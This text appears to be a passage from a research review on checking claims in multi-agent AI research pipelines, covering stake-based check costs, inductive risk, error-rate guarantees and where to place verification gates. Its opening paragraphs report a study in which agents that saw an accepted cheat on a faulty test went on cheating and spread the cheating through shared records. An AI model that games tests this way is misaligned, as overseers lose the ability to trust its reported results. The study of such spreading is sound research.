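A research pipeline could have a similar problem. If a subagent links a claim to a source that is relevant but doesn't support it, and a program marks the citation "passed", other subagents might learn that a relevant link is enough to pass. Vaid didn't test this. All the tasks involved programming, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

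The way agents share work also affects whether cheating spreads. Among agents that went on to a new problem themselves, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Subagents that work separately and return short notes should therefore be less likely to pick up cheating than agents that read one another's full work in a shared record.

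### The case for using the same model again

A check by the same model can still be useful if it runs in a new session with access to the source. Many errors in a pipeline arise because the agent that wrote the claim never saw the relevant text. Suppose a treatment cut strokes by 12% in a trial of patients over 75, but the lead agent received only "cuts strokes by 12%" and so couldn't have known about the age limit. A new session of the same model, given the trial report, can read "in patients over 75" and reject the claim. A different model without the report would have to rely on what it already knew, so for this error, giving the checker the report matters more than using a different model.

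The argument is weaker when the author misread the source itself. In Bara's experiment, one model repeatedly extracted information from the same document, and its errors had a correlation of 0.72. By Kohli's formula, 32 such readings are worth about 1.4 independent ones. If two checkers each missed 20% of errors and their misses were as strongly correlated, both would miss the same 15.5% of errors. Bara used artificial documents, so the figure for real trial reports may differ. But if a model has confused the 12% reduction in strokes with the share of patients who dropped out, another session of the same model is a worse second check than a capable model from another family or a program that recalculates the reduction from the patient counts.

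## How much checking the stakes justify

A check by a second model, a program or a person takes time and money, and for many claims it isn't worthwhile. Whether a check is worthwhile depends largely on the claim's stakes.

### What raises or lowers the stakes

Suppose a doctor reads in a report that a drug "cuts strokes by 12%" and prescribes it to a 55-year-old, although the trial covered only patients over 75. The patient's losses include the price of the tablets and any side effects. Some of these losses are reversible, because the patient can stop taking the drug, but a serious bleed may do permanent harm.

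The total loss also grows with the number of patients, and therefore with the time until somebody notices the error. If doctors start 100 younger patients on the drug each month, an error that lasts two years affects 2,400 people, while one caught by a colleague after a month affects 100.

None of this matters unless the claim changes what someone does. A rough estimate of the stakes is therefore:

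L = chance that the error changes the decision × number of people affected × loss to each that nobody can undo

Suppose the report also places the trial in Sweden, when it took place in Norway. The doctor would treat the same patients in the same way, so L is zero for this decision, however many doctors read the report. The error could still matter to a researcher who looks for the trial in the wrong country's registry. It also makes the 12% less trustworthy, because the agent may have been reading about a different trial.

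The size of an error matters in the same way. If a doctor would prescribe the drug for any reduction above 5%, misreading 12% as 21% doesn't change the decision, but misreading 2% as 12% does.

The philosophy paper *What's A(t) Stake?* (Baumann, 2024) distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes. Action-stakes are the ones that matter for a research pipeline. For example, a claim about strokes has low stakes if nobody will act on it, even though a stroke is a grave event.

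### A rule for choosing a check

Anand and Singh also use their error-propagation equation to decide which check is worth its price. As before, g is the probability that an agent makes a new error, m the share of inputs that are wrong and r the check's catch rate. With k as the price of the check, the expected cost of handling one output is:

k + L[g + (1 − g)(1 − r)m]

Now compare a cheaper check (k₁, r₁) with a dearer one (k₂, r₂). The agent's own errors cost the same in both cases, so that term cancels. The dearer check is worth its extra cost if:

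k₂ − k₁ ≤ L(1 − g)m(r₂ − r₁)

The right-hand side is the loss that the better check prevents on average. The factor 1 − g is there because catching an inherited error doesn't save the output if the agent then makes a mistake of its own.

In an example with invented checks, 10% of inputs are wrong (m = 0.10) and the agent makes a new error 5% of the time (g = 0.05), so (1 − g)m = 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. Opening the source costs $0.95 more than an automatic check and catches 40 percentage points more of the errors, so it becomes worthwhile when the loss from a missed error reaches $0.95 / (0.095 × 0.40) = $25.

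| Check | Price | Catch rate | Worthwhile from a loss of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | $0.05 | 50% | about $1 |
| Opening the source | $1 | 90% | $25 |
| Independent expert | $40 | 98% | about $5,100 |

The next table shows the expected cost per output, including the price of the check.

| Loss if wrong | No check | Automatic | Opening the source | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | **$0.07** | $0.10 | $1.03 | $40.03 |
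| $10 | $1.45 | **$1.03** | $1.60 | $40.52 |
| $1,000 | $145.00 | $97.55 | **$60.50** | $91.90 |
| $100,000 | $14,500 | $9,750 | $5,951 | **$5,230** |

In the bottom row, $5,000 of the $5,230 comes from the agent's own new errors, which no check on its input can catch.

The estimate of L can be very rough, because opening the source is the best choice for any L between $25 and $5,100.

The thresholds also depend on m, the share of inputs that are wrong. If only 1% were wrong, each threshold would be ten times as high, and opening the source would be worthwhile only with at least $250 at stake. If half were wrong, $5 would be enough. Notes that combine several documents contain far more mistakes than extracts from one document, so a claim from such a note can justify opening the source when the same claim from an extract would not.

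Anand and Singh warn that the rule holds only if m stays fixed. If every agent in a long chain runs the same check, a better check also means fewer wrong inputs for later agents, so one has to compare total costs at the long-run error rates. With the same invented numbers, opening the source is then worthwhile at stakes of about $24 or more, nearly the same as before. Expert review is worthwhile only from about $9,100, because few inherited errors remain for an expert to catch when every agent already opens the source. The automatic check is worthwhile from about 6 cents, because without any checks nearly every output eventually goes wrong.

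A cheap check can also stop working without anyone noticing. For example, a program that tests links might start counting a site's "access denied" page as a working source. Anand and Singh simulated a controller that receives imperfect warnings of such a failure, estimates how likely it is, and picks the check with the lowest expected cost. In one example, it used the cheap check until the estimated probability of failure reached about 35%, then switched to the most expensive one. With reliable warnings, about 14% of outputs were wrong, compared with 18% for the best fixed mix of checks at the same spending. With uninformative warnings, the controller gained nothing. The costs were invented, so the simulations don't show how much a real pipeline would gain.

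### One claim in three settings

The table applies the thresholds to "cuts strokes by 12%", again with invented figures.

| Setting | What the error might lead to | L | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual answer | A 1 in 10 chance that one reader of 55 books an unnecessary $50 appointment | $5 | Automatic |
| Company memo | A 1 in 10 chance that the company pays for a $20,000 market study it doesn't need | $2,000 | Opening the source |
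| Dosing guideline | A 1 in 2 chance that doctors treat 3,000 younger patients a year at $400 each, until someone notices after two years | $1.2 million | Independent expert |

An automatic check that only looks for "12%" in the trial report would miss the error in the casual answer. Opening the source still isn't justified under the rule when the loss is $5. But if the subagent's note includes the words "in patients over 75", the agent that writes the answer can include them with almost no extra work.

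For the guideline, the rule allows far more than $40. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 98% would be worth up to about $9,100, enough to pay for many hours of an expert's time. The $1.2 million estimate covers only the price of the drug, so any harm from side effects would justify spending more. The agent's own 5% error rate would still cost an expected $60,000, so someone also has to check the finished sentence.

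### The older argument about evidence and the cost of error

Philosophers of science have long argued that the evidence a claim requires depends on the harm a mistake would do. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, given how serious a mistake would be. We would demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is now called inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel.

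Rudner gives no formula, but one follows from comparing expected losses. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, L the loss from accepting it if it is false, and B the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim costs (1 − p)L on average and rejecting it costs pB, so accepting is the better choice when:

p ≥ L / (L + B)

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a 50% probability that the claim is true is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad, the probability has to reach 99%.

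Whether to accept a claim and whether to check it further are separate decisions. A claim may still be below 99% confidence when no available check is worth the effort. The pipeline should then leave the claim out or label it unverified.

One objection is that scientists should only estimate probabilities and let other people decide what to do with them. In a pipeline, a subagent would report that a claim is 90% likely to be true, and the doctor would decide whether that is enough. Rudner replies that anyone who states a probability of 90% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so must still judge whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough given the stakes. This reply is open to doubt, because an agent can be 90% confident of something without accepting a statement about its own confidence.

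Douglas gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. By the time researchers state a probability, they have already made many choices that could be wrong, and other people can't see most of them. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of rats dosed with dioxin, a pollutant, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists have examined the same liver slides at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some growths and settled the matter by majority vote.

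A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and risks weak regulation, while one who classifies them all as cancers risks imposing needless costs on industry. Regulators who see only the totals can't weigh these choices for themselves. The 1990 review led Maine to relax its rules.

Subagents make similar choices, such as whether "over 75" can become "older patients" or whether a wide confidence interval is worth mentioning. If the note gives only "12%" and a probability, neither the lead agent nor the doctor can tell what the subagent decided. The user can therefore weigh the errors properly only if they also get the evidence, such as the exact passage.

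### Do the stakes change what one knows?

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and argue that the stakes affect both when to accept a claim and whether a person knows it. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, Stanley holds that whether a true belief counts as knowledge depends partly on how much is at stake for the believer.

*Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (Fantl and McGrath, 2002) illustrates the idea with a train leaving Boston. A stranger on the platform says it makes all the small stops, including Foxboro, and that the ticket office told him so. If you are on holiday and hardly care, his word seems good enough for you to know that the train stops there. If your career depends on reaching Foxboro, the same second-hand evidence doesn't seem good enough, and you should check.

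Fantl and McGrath don't rely on intuition alone. Their argument links knowledge to action:

1. You know that the train stops in Foxboro.
2. You know that if it stops there, boarding it is the best thing you can do.
3. So you know that boarding it is the best thing you can do.
4. So it is rational to board.

When your career is at stake, it isn't rational to board without checking, so one of the starting points must be false. Fantl and McGrath reject the first. They hold that you don't know that the train stops in Foxboro, although a holidaymaker with the same evidence does know this.

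Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, denies that knowing something is always enough to justify acting on it. A surgeon examines a patient in the morning and knows that the left kidney is diseased, but still reads the patient's notes before operating that afternoon. It seems natural to say that the surgeon knows which kidney is diseased and should check anyway, because removing the wrong one would be terrible. Brown holds that the standard for relying on a belief varies with the situation and is sometimes higher than knowledge.

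Weatherson (2024), in *Interests*, believes that most philosophers writing on such cases take this kind of view, but argues that it has a consequence that sounds contradictory. Someone who knows the date of a battle but refuses a disastrous bet on it would have to say that the battle took place in 1415 but might not have. However, ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour Stanley. *Practical Interests, Relevant Alternatives, and Knowledge Attributions* describes an experiment in which raising the stakes in Stanley's stories about whether a bank will be open didn't stop most people from attributing knowledge. This weakens the appeal to common intuitions but not Fantl and McGrath's four-step argument.

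A research pipeline doesn't need to settle the dispute, because both sides agree that the passenger and the surgeon should check, but the dispute does affect how to label a claim. If the stakes affect knowledge, a claim marked "known" for a casual answer may not deserve that label in a dosing guideline, even on the same evidence. A record of the checks stays accurate on either view, so "matches the trial report, not reviewed by an expert" is a safer label than "verified".

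The debate also helps to explain what "high stakes" should mean. In a later reply to critics, Fantl and McGrath distinguish their view from the idea that knowledge depends on how much is at stake. They had argued that if you know something, any remaining doubt about it must make no difference to what you should do. Their test resembles asking whether an error would change the decision. Weatherson holds that people lose knowledge when the odds are long, not when the stakes are high. The cost rule likewise compares the loss with the cost of avoiding it, so it would select the same check if every price and every loss were 1,000 times as large.

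A needless risk can be a mistake even when little is at stake. In one of Weatherson's examples, a player can win $50 by correctly judging whether a statement is true, and can choose either "two plus two equals four" or a statement about the date of a battle. Choosing the battle is irrational, even for someone who read the date in a good book the night before, because the safer choice pays the same. If a checked sentence and an unchecked one would serve a report equally well, the lead agent should use the checked one, even in a casual answer.

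### Fixing an acceptable error rate

The harm from a wrong medical claim is hard to quantify, and a team may prefer not to try. It can instead choose an acceptable error rate and adjust its checker to meet it.

This approach draws on conformal methods. In a simple version, a team collects past outputs it knows to be correct, records the checker's suspicion score for each one, and sets the cutoff so that only 5% of them score higher. If new outputs resemble the old ones, the checker will reject about 5% of the correct ones. This holds even if its scores are poor at detecting errors, though it will then catch fewer of them.

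A checker that scores an agent's work after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting these alarms. After each step, it compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. The larger the ratio, the stronger the evidence of failure. The method sets the cutoff at a ratio that few successful past runs exceeded at any step. The user chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate (α) and the acceptable chance that the true rate exceeds it (δ).

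*E-valuator* tested its method on six sets of questions with three agents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, it set the maximum false-alarm rate at 40%. The method stopped 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's scores without adjustment stopped 84% of failed runs, but also 60% of successful ones.

A limit on false alarms protects good work, whereas high stakes call for a limit on missed errors. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can get one by swapping the roles of success and failure. The team then needs examples of known failures, and the number rises quickly as the limit gets stricter:

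n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Here α is the largest acceptable share of missed failures. With a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, setting the cutoff requires at least 59 known failures for α = 5%, 299 for α = 1%, and 2,995 for α = 0.1%. With only that many, the cutoff is so cautious that it may also reject many correct outputs.

Even with a guaranteed miss rate, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on how many outputs were wrong before checking. Suppose a checker misses 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 30% of correct ones. If 10% of all outputs are wrong, about 0.8% of the accepted ones will be wrong, but if half are wrong, 6.7% will be. The guarantee is also an average, so a pipeline could miss 1% of errors overall while missing most of those about drug doses. A team that cares about doses therefore needs a separate set of examples for them.

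This approach still requires judging the stakes, because someone has to choose between 5% and 0.1%. Rudner makes the same point about statisticians' significance levels, which became standard without a firm theoretical basis.

*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that each decision is correct instead of guaranteeing an error rate. Its system, GLEAN, checks agents that diagnose three abdominal diseases from hospital records. A language model rates how well each step of the diagnosis follows published clinical guidelines. GLEAN adds up the ratings, giving later steps more weight, and converts the total into a probability using 100 diagnoses already marked right or wrong.

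If the result is too uncertain, GLEAN consults another guideline and tests whether the agent's steps would fit a rival diagnosis just as well. With the larger of two models, these extra checks lowered the error rate among the most confident half of the diagnoses from 12.7% to 10.8%. Most of the benefit came from checking a fairly small share of the cases. An error rate of 10.8% may still be far too high for patient care, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that the system support qualified clinicians, not replace them.

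GLEAN decides when to check further by uncertainty alone, which can direct effort to the wrong claims. Suppose one claim is 60% likely to be true and would cause a $10 loss if wrong, so its expected loss is $4. Another is 98% likely to be true but would cause a $100,000 loss if wrong, so its expected loss is $2,000. An uncertainty trigger would select the first claim, but multiplying GLEAN's probability of error by the loss would select the second. Using uncertainty and potential loss together therefore works better than using either alone.

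### Objections to checking by stakes

A subagent that extracts "12%" may not have been told whether the figure will appear in an essay or a hospital guideline. The lead agent can tell it how serious a mistake would be without revealing which answer the user hopes for. A subagent that has been told the hoped-for answer may be more inclined to find it. Douglas discusses a similar danger with pathologists, who can guard against it by examining slides without knowing which animals received the chemical. This doesn't always work, and in the dioxin study, signs of liver damage gave away the high-dose slides.

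A subagent can also make later checks cheaper, even without knowing the stakes, by saving the exact passage from the source. If this cut the cost of checking the source from $1 to 20 cents, the check would be worthwhile once the potential loss reached about $4, instead of $25.

*People reuse findings in higher-stakes settings.* A company employee might copy the casual answer about the drug into a memo, and a hospital might then cite the memo. The Kociba study began as one company's research and became central to government limits on dioxin. The estimate of L can account for reuse by adding the stakes of each later use, multiplied by the probability of that use. Suppose the casual answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the company memo and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the dosing guideline. Using the earlier estimates, the stakes rise from $5 to $5 + $2 + $120 = $127, enough to justify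 opening the source.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the least likely use. But the calculation assumes nobody checks the claim again before putting it in the guideline. If the record shows which checks are missing, checking a few claims when their use changes usually takes less work than checking every casual answer as if it might become medical advice.

Having many claims to check doesn't by itself justify checking each one more, because the total cost of checking grows along with the losses from errors. If each of 200 claims in a report has a 5% chance of being wrong, about ten will be. When a wrong claim costs 50 cents, the automatic check prevents about 2.4 cents of loss per claim and costs 5 cents. For a million claims, it would prevent about $24,000 of loss and cost $50,000.

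The objection holds when errors together do more harm than the sum of the harm each would do alone. If a recommendation depends on 20 claims, each claim has the same stakes as the whole recommendation. If each is 99% likely to be true and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only 82%. Readers who find ten small mistakes may also stop trusting the report's correct claims, and assessing the harm of each error separately misses that loss.

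*The cost rule works poorly for catastrophic losses.* Rudner asks how certain the Manhattan Project's scientists demanded to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. If L is large enough, the cost rule would justify almost any amount of checking, and the answer would depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that people can't recover from, because there may be no later cases to balance it.

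Setting a fixed error rate doesn't solve this, because by the formula above, confirming that the checks miss no more than one failure in a million would take about 3 million known failures. A more practical approach is to change the decision so that an error can't cause the full loss. For example, a hospital could give a new dose to a few closely monitored patients before changing its guideline. If the decision can't be changed this way, the people responsible should not base the action on the pipeline's claim, however many automated checks it has passed.

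*False alarms cost something too.* Anand and Singh's formula leaves them out. If F is the cost of rejecting a correct input and f is the false-alarm rate, the dearer check is worthwhile when:

(k₂ − k₁) + F(1 − m)(f₂ − f₁) ≤ L(1 − g)m(r₂ − r₁)

If the automatic check rejects 10% of correct inputs and each of those rejections costs $1 in extra reading, its effective price rises from 5 to 14 cents. The check is then worthwhile only when the potential loss is at least about $3, instead of $1.

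A false alarm can do much more harm than adding extra reading. If a pipeline drops a true warning about a side effect, patients may be harmed. Making a checker stricter then only trades one danger for another. Douglas points out that in animal studies, reducing both kinds of error takes a better test, such as a larger group of animals, and a two-year cancer study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million. For a claim in a research report, a better test may cost only a dollar, the assumed price of opening the source.

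## Where in the chain to place the checks

If a pipeline can run only one careful check between the first search and the finished report, it could check the subagents' notes before the lead agent reads them, or the report before the user does. An early check can stop an error before other agents build on it, but it misses any error made later. A late check covers the whole chain, but by then a wrong figure may be part of a conclusion that is hard to compare with any source.

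### Four agents and 346 wrong figures

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured the advantage of checking early in a chain of four agents that wrote financial analyses. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios from them, a writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checked the text for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher received only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer never saw the filings.

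The experiment used 140 questions with known answers. Once the first agent had finished, a program changed two or three figures per question, 346 in all, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In one illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the paragraph.

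Singh and Pawar first tested how easy the errors were to detect at each stage. A GPT-4o judge looked for suspicious claims without seeing any source, and a program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output checked | Model judge | Number-matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
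| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones. The reviewer's editing made little difference.

A second experiment compared three versions of the chain. One had no checks, one ran a number-matching program after the last agent, and one ran the same program as a gate at each of the three handoffs. When a gate found a wrong figure, it attached a correction for the next agent.

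| Result | No checks | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The first gate flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Together they added about 0.9 seconds to a run, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies at all, and they recommend prioritizing the first gate.

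The quality score was lower because, in 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but didn't use the correction, which left a gap in the analysis. The grader judged only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could outscore a correct one with a gap.

### What the comparison can and can't show

The end check ran after the last agent, so no agent could act on its findings. The 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check therefore can't be an effect of checking, and most likely reflects chance variation between runs. A fairer comparison would have sent the flagged report back to the writer. In the first experiment, the matching program still flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text, compared with 91.9% at the start. Early checking was better in that experiment, but by much less than the gap between 16.2% and 58.4% suggests.

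The design also favours the first gate, because every error was already in the text when that gate ran. The first gate can't detect errors made later, such as when an analyst divides the wrong two numbers or a writer reports a fall as a rise.

Real pipelines also lack the answer key that the gates used. The closest substitute is a saved passage from the source, but matching a claim to the right passage is slower and less reliable than matching a number to a known answer. Without either, a checker has to judge whether the claim is plausible. Five models tried this on the first agent's output and detected between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. They did worse on dollar amounts than on percentages, because a large company's costs can still look plausible when the figure is 13% too high. The experiment did not include errors of less than 5%, which could be even harder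 to notice.

The third gate's 10.7% catch rate understates how well late checking worked. It is a share of all 346 planted errors, but only 24.6% of them, about 85, were still in the writer's text when that gate ran. If the gate flagged only errors that were still there, it caught 37 of 85, or 44%. By the same calculation, the second gate caught 74% and the first 78%. The GPT-4o judge's decline may be overstated for the same reason. In the second experiment, 39% of the planted errors had left the text by the end even without any checks, so some of the errors counted as missed by the judge in the first experiment may no longer have been in the text.

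Flagging an error also didn't guarantee its removal. After the first gate had flagged 75.4% of the errors, 70.2% were still in the analyst's output. The biggest drop came one step later, when the share fell to 24.6% in the writer's text. The second gate's repeated warning may have caused this, or the writer may have acted on the first gate's correction. No version of the chain had only the first gate, so the study doesn't show that one early gate would be enough.

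Singh and Pawar predict survival by multiplying the shares of errors that each gate failed to flag:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%, and they attribute the difference to reformatted numbers, rounding and unit conversion. Multiplying the gates' miss rates would give the share of errors that no gate flagged only if the misses were independent, and they were not. The share that passed all three gates unflagged was 23.1%. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two caught only 5 of those. All three used the same method, so a figure written in a form that the program couldn't match at one handoff was likely to get past the next one too.

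Another limit is that neither experiment used one of the strongest models of 2026. The first ran its chain on GPT-4o mini and the second on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Better agents might question an odd figure or follow a correction more reliably. The study is good evidence that a correction helps more while later agents can still use it, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to a current research pipeline.

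### Where errors enter

The advice to check early seems to conflict with Hirsch and colleagues' finding that 84.7% of the traced errors in AI-Q's finished reports began with the lead agent. Anand and Singh's equation implies that even a perfect check on everything the lead agent received would have left those errors in place.

The two findings are compatible because the errors entered at different places. Let *x* be the share of errors already present when an early check runs, *a* the early check's catch rate and *b* the catch rate of a check on the finished report. If the pipeline repairs whatever it catches, the early check removes more errors when:

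x > b / a

With the GPT-4o judge's rates, 50.9% at the end and 72.0% at the start, the early check catches more errors than the late one if more than 71% of the errors are already present when it runs. With the matching program's rates, the threshold is 73%. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, that share, *x*, was 100%. In AI-Q it was about 15%, so the late check would catch far more. The late check would also catch more in MS-Agent, where 52.6% of the traced errors began with the lead agent.

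These thresholds are rough. The late catch rates come from errors that had passed through the whole chain. A mistake the last agent has just made may be easier to spot, which would favour the late check. On the other hand, Hirsch and colleagues' tracing stops at the first agent that fails, so it may undercount earlier errors.

A single report can contain both kinds of error, as these invented examples from the stroke trial illustrate.

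| Error | Where it enters | Earliest useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent records 21% instead of 12% | Subagent's note | Compare the note with the trial report |
| The lead agent leaves out "in patients over 75" | Draft | Compare the draft with the note or the trial report |
| An editor changes "may reduce" to "reduces" | Edited report | Compare the edited sentence with the draft |

A check on the finished report could catch all three if the checker had the exact passage from the trial report. Singh and Pawar's reviewer failed partly because it never received the filings. They suggest handoffs that preserve sources in structured form as a possible alternative to gates, but didn't test them. Checking late is therefore less of a disadvantage when each claim stays linked to its evidence.

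To place checks well, a team has to find out where its own pipeline goes wrong. *BLADE* (2026) describes a way to do this after a failed run by examining how each agent used its inputs and distinguishing new errors, inherited errors and repairs. Counting every local mistake would be misleading, because later agents may correct some and others may hardly affect the result.

### Placing a few strong correctors

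An error in a multi-agent system matters more in some places than in others. In *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, Itkin (2026) asks where to place a few expensive, reliable models among many cheap ones. In the paper's main model, each agent repeatedly moves its belief towards the average of its neighbours' beliefs, while some unknown agents pull away from the truth. A corrector attached to an agent pulls it back towards the truth, and a more expensive corrector pulls harder.

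A corrector reduces the error by less when others are already in place, because they have already removed part of the problem. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. It justifies repeatedly adding the corrector that reduces the error most per dollar until the budget runs out. With a preliminary search over small starting sets, this procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest error reduction possible within the budget.

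The 63% is a share of the error reduction that the best possible placement would achieve, not of the total error. If the best placement would lower the error measure from 100 to 20, a reduction of 80, the procedure guarantees a reduction of at least 50.6, which leaves no more than 49.4. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the group reaches any chosen level of accuracy at the lowest cost, and the result holds only for groups that behave as the model assumes.

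Whether to use a few strong correctors or many medium ones depends on how quickly quality rises with cost. Itkin gave models of different sizes a passage of evidence and asked them to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one. The Qwen3 models' average probability for the correct answer rose from 0.86 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.94 at 1.7 billion, then levelled off near 0.95. For this task, many small correctors would be the better choice. When the models had to predict a program's output, their scores stayed at chance up to 1.7 billion parameters and then climbed to 0.72 at 14 billion, so a few larger models made more sense.

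The placement of correctors also mattered. In a group of 25 small language model agents, 6 of them fixed on a falsehood, the truth had an even chance of winning with about 1.7 correctors on the best-connected agents, or about 7 placed at random. But the agents in this test had no evidence and only followed their neighbours. As Itkin gave them more evidence, the advantage of good placement shrank from 75 percentage points to zero.

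Research agents don't average their beliefs, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. The most connected text in a pipeline is usually the lead agent's plan or a shared memory, because many agents read it. Yu and colleagues found that an error in material all the agents shared did far more damage than an error in one agent's input, which is a better reason than the guarantee to check such text first. Singh and Pawar likewise recommend checking findings before an agent writes them to memory and where the work of parallel agents comes together. However, a checker in such a position can spread its own mistakes. In Itkin's model, a moderately reliable corrector attached to a dominant agent can mislead the whole group.

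### What a fresh agent loses and gains

A handoff is an obvious place for a check because the work has already paused there. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the harm and benefit of handing work over. The attention tax is the extra mistakes an agent makes as its context grows, and the handoff tax is the harm done by what a summary leaves out. Dividing the work is worthwhile when the attention tax it avoids exceeds the handoff tax.

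They tested the model on ledgers of up to 100 transactions, comparing a single agent with a chain of agents that handled five transactions each and left a note for the next. From separate measurements, the model predicted that the chain would do better on ledgers of ten or more transactions. With 20 transactions, the chain got the final balance right in 64% of cases and the single agent in 49%. With 100, the figures were 10% and 0%. Both systems used the same language model, gpt-oss-20b, and no others were tested. Because no ledger had fewer than 20 transactions, the experiment didn't test whether the single agent does better on short ones.

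Some transactions in the ledgers were fees calculated as a percentage of the current balance, so an error in the balance carried over into the fee. Late in the chain, agents got 3 of 55 fees wrong when the previous balance was right, and 283 of 340 wrong when it was not. The notes did not cause these errors, since in a separate set of 100 handoffs, 99 passed on the reported balance unchanged. Checking the balance at a handoff could therefore prevent many later errors. In a research pipeline, the equivalent would be checking a figure that other agents use in their calculations.

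The theory also covers verifiers, although the ledger experiment had none. Let *e* be the chance that a step fails, *q* the checker's catch rate and *s* the chance that the checker shares the cause of the failure. The effective catch rate is then *q*(1 − *s*). If the system retries each detected failure once and the retry fails with probability *r*, the remaining failure rate is:

e[1 − q(1 − s)] + e·q(1 − s)·r

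Suppose a step fails 10% of the time, the checker catches 80% of failures whose cause it doesn't share, and 20% of retries fail. If an agent checks itself and shares the cause in 75% of cases, the failure rate falls only to 8.4%. If a fresh checker shares the cause in 25% of cases, the rate falls to 5.2%. At a step that fails 2% of the time, the fresh checker would lower the failure rate by only about one percentage point.

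Checks should go at handoffs and at the steps most likely to fail, such as the last ones before an agent hands over its work. The case for checking at handoffs depends on a fresh checker sharing fewer of the working agent's mistakes. Anchan and Sen call this plausible but untested, and Song's comparisons of fresh and continuing sessions give it only weak support. A checker also uses tokens that the working agent could have used for reasoning. If that extra reasoning would prevent more failures than the check would, the pipeline is better off without the check.

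### Writing the checks into the plan

Before any subagent starts work, a lead agent can decide what to check. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called VeriMAP that does this. Its planner divides a task into subtasks and writes pass criteria for each, as Python code or as instructions for a model. An output must meet every criterion before the next agent receives it. After three failed attempts, the planner receives a record of what went wrong and writes a new plan.

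The table compares VeriMAP with the same kind of team using a general-purpose verifier or no verifier, and with a single GPT-4.1 agent. GPT-4.1 also planned for the teams, and the much weaker GPT-4o mini did the subtasks.

| Task | Single agent | Team, no verifier | Team, general verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Hard programming problems | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
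| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Planned criteria helped a great deal with programming and mathematics. On the document questions, which are closest to research, they beat a general verifier by only 0.6 percentage points. When other models did the planning, the criteria did worse than the general verifier, by 10 points with OpenAI's o3 and 14.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.

The kind of criterion probably explains much of this. The planner wrote an average of 14 code checks per task on the hard programming problems, but about one for every four tasks on the document questions, where it relied almost entirely on instructions for a model. A model following these instructions rejected correct answers less often than the general verifier did (4.8% against 14.2%) but accepted wrong ones slightly more often (21.2% against 18.8%).

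A check written by the planner can also test an answer against the original problem. In one of the mathematics problems, an agent had to find values of *x* for which an equation had no solution, whatever the value of a second variable. It answered 2 and −2, although −2 always solves the equation. The general verifier looked only at the agent's rearranged formula and accepted both. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that put each answer back into the original equation, and this check found the mistake. A research check likewise needs access to the original source, such as the trial report behind a calculated figure.

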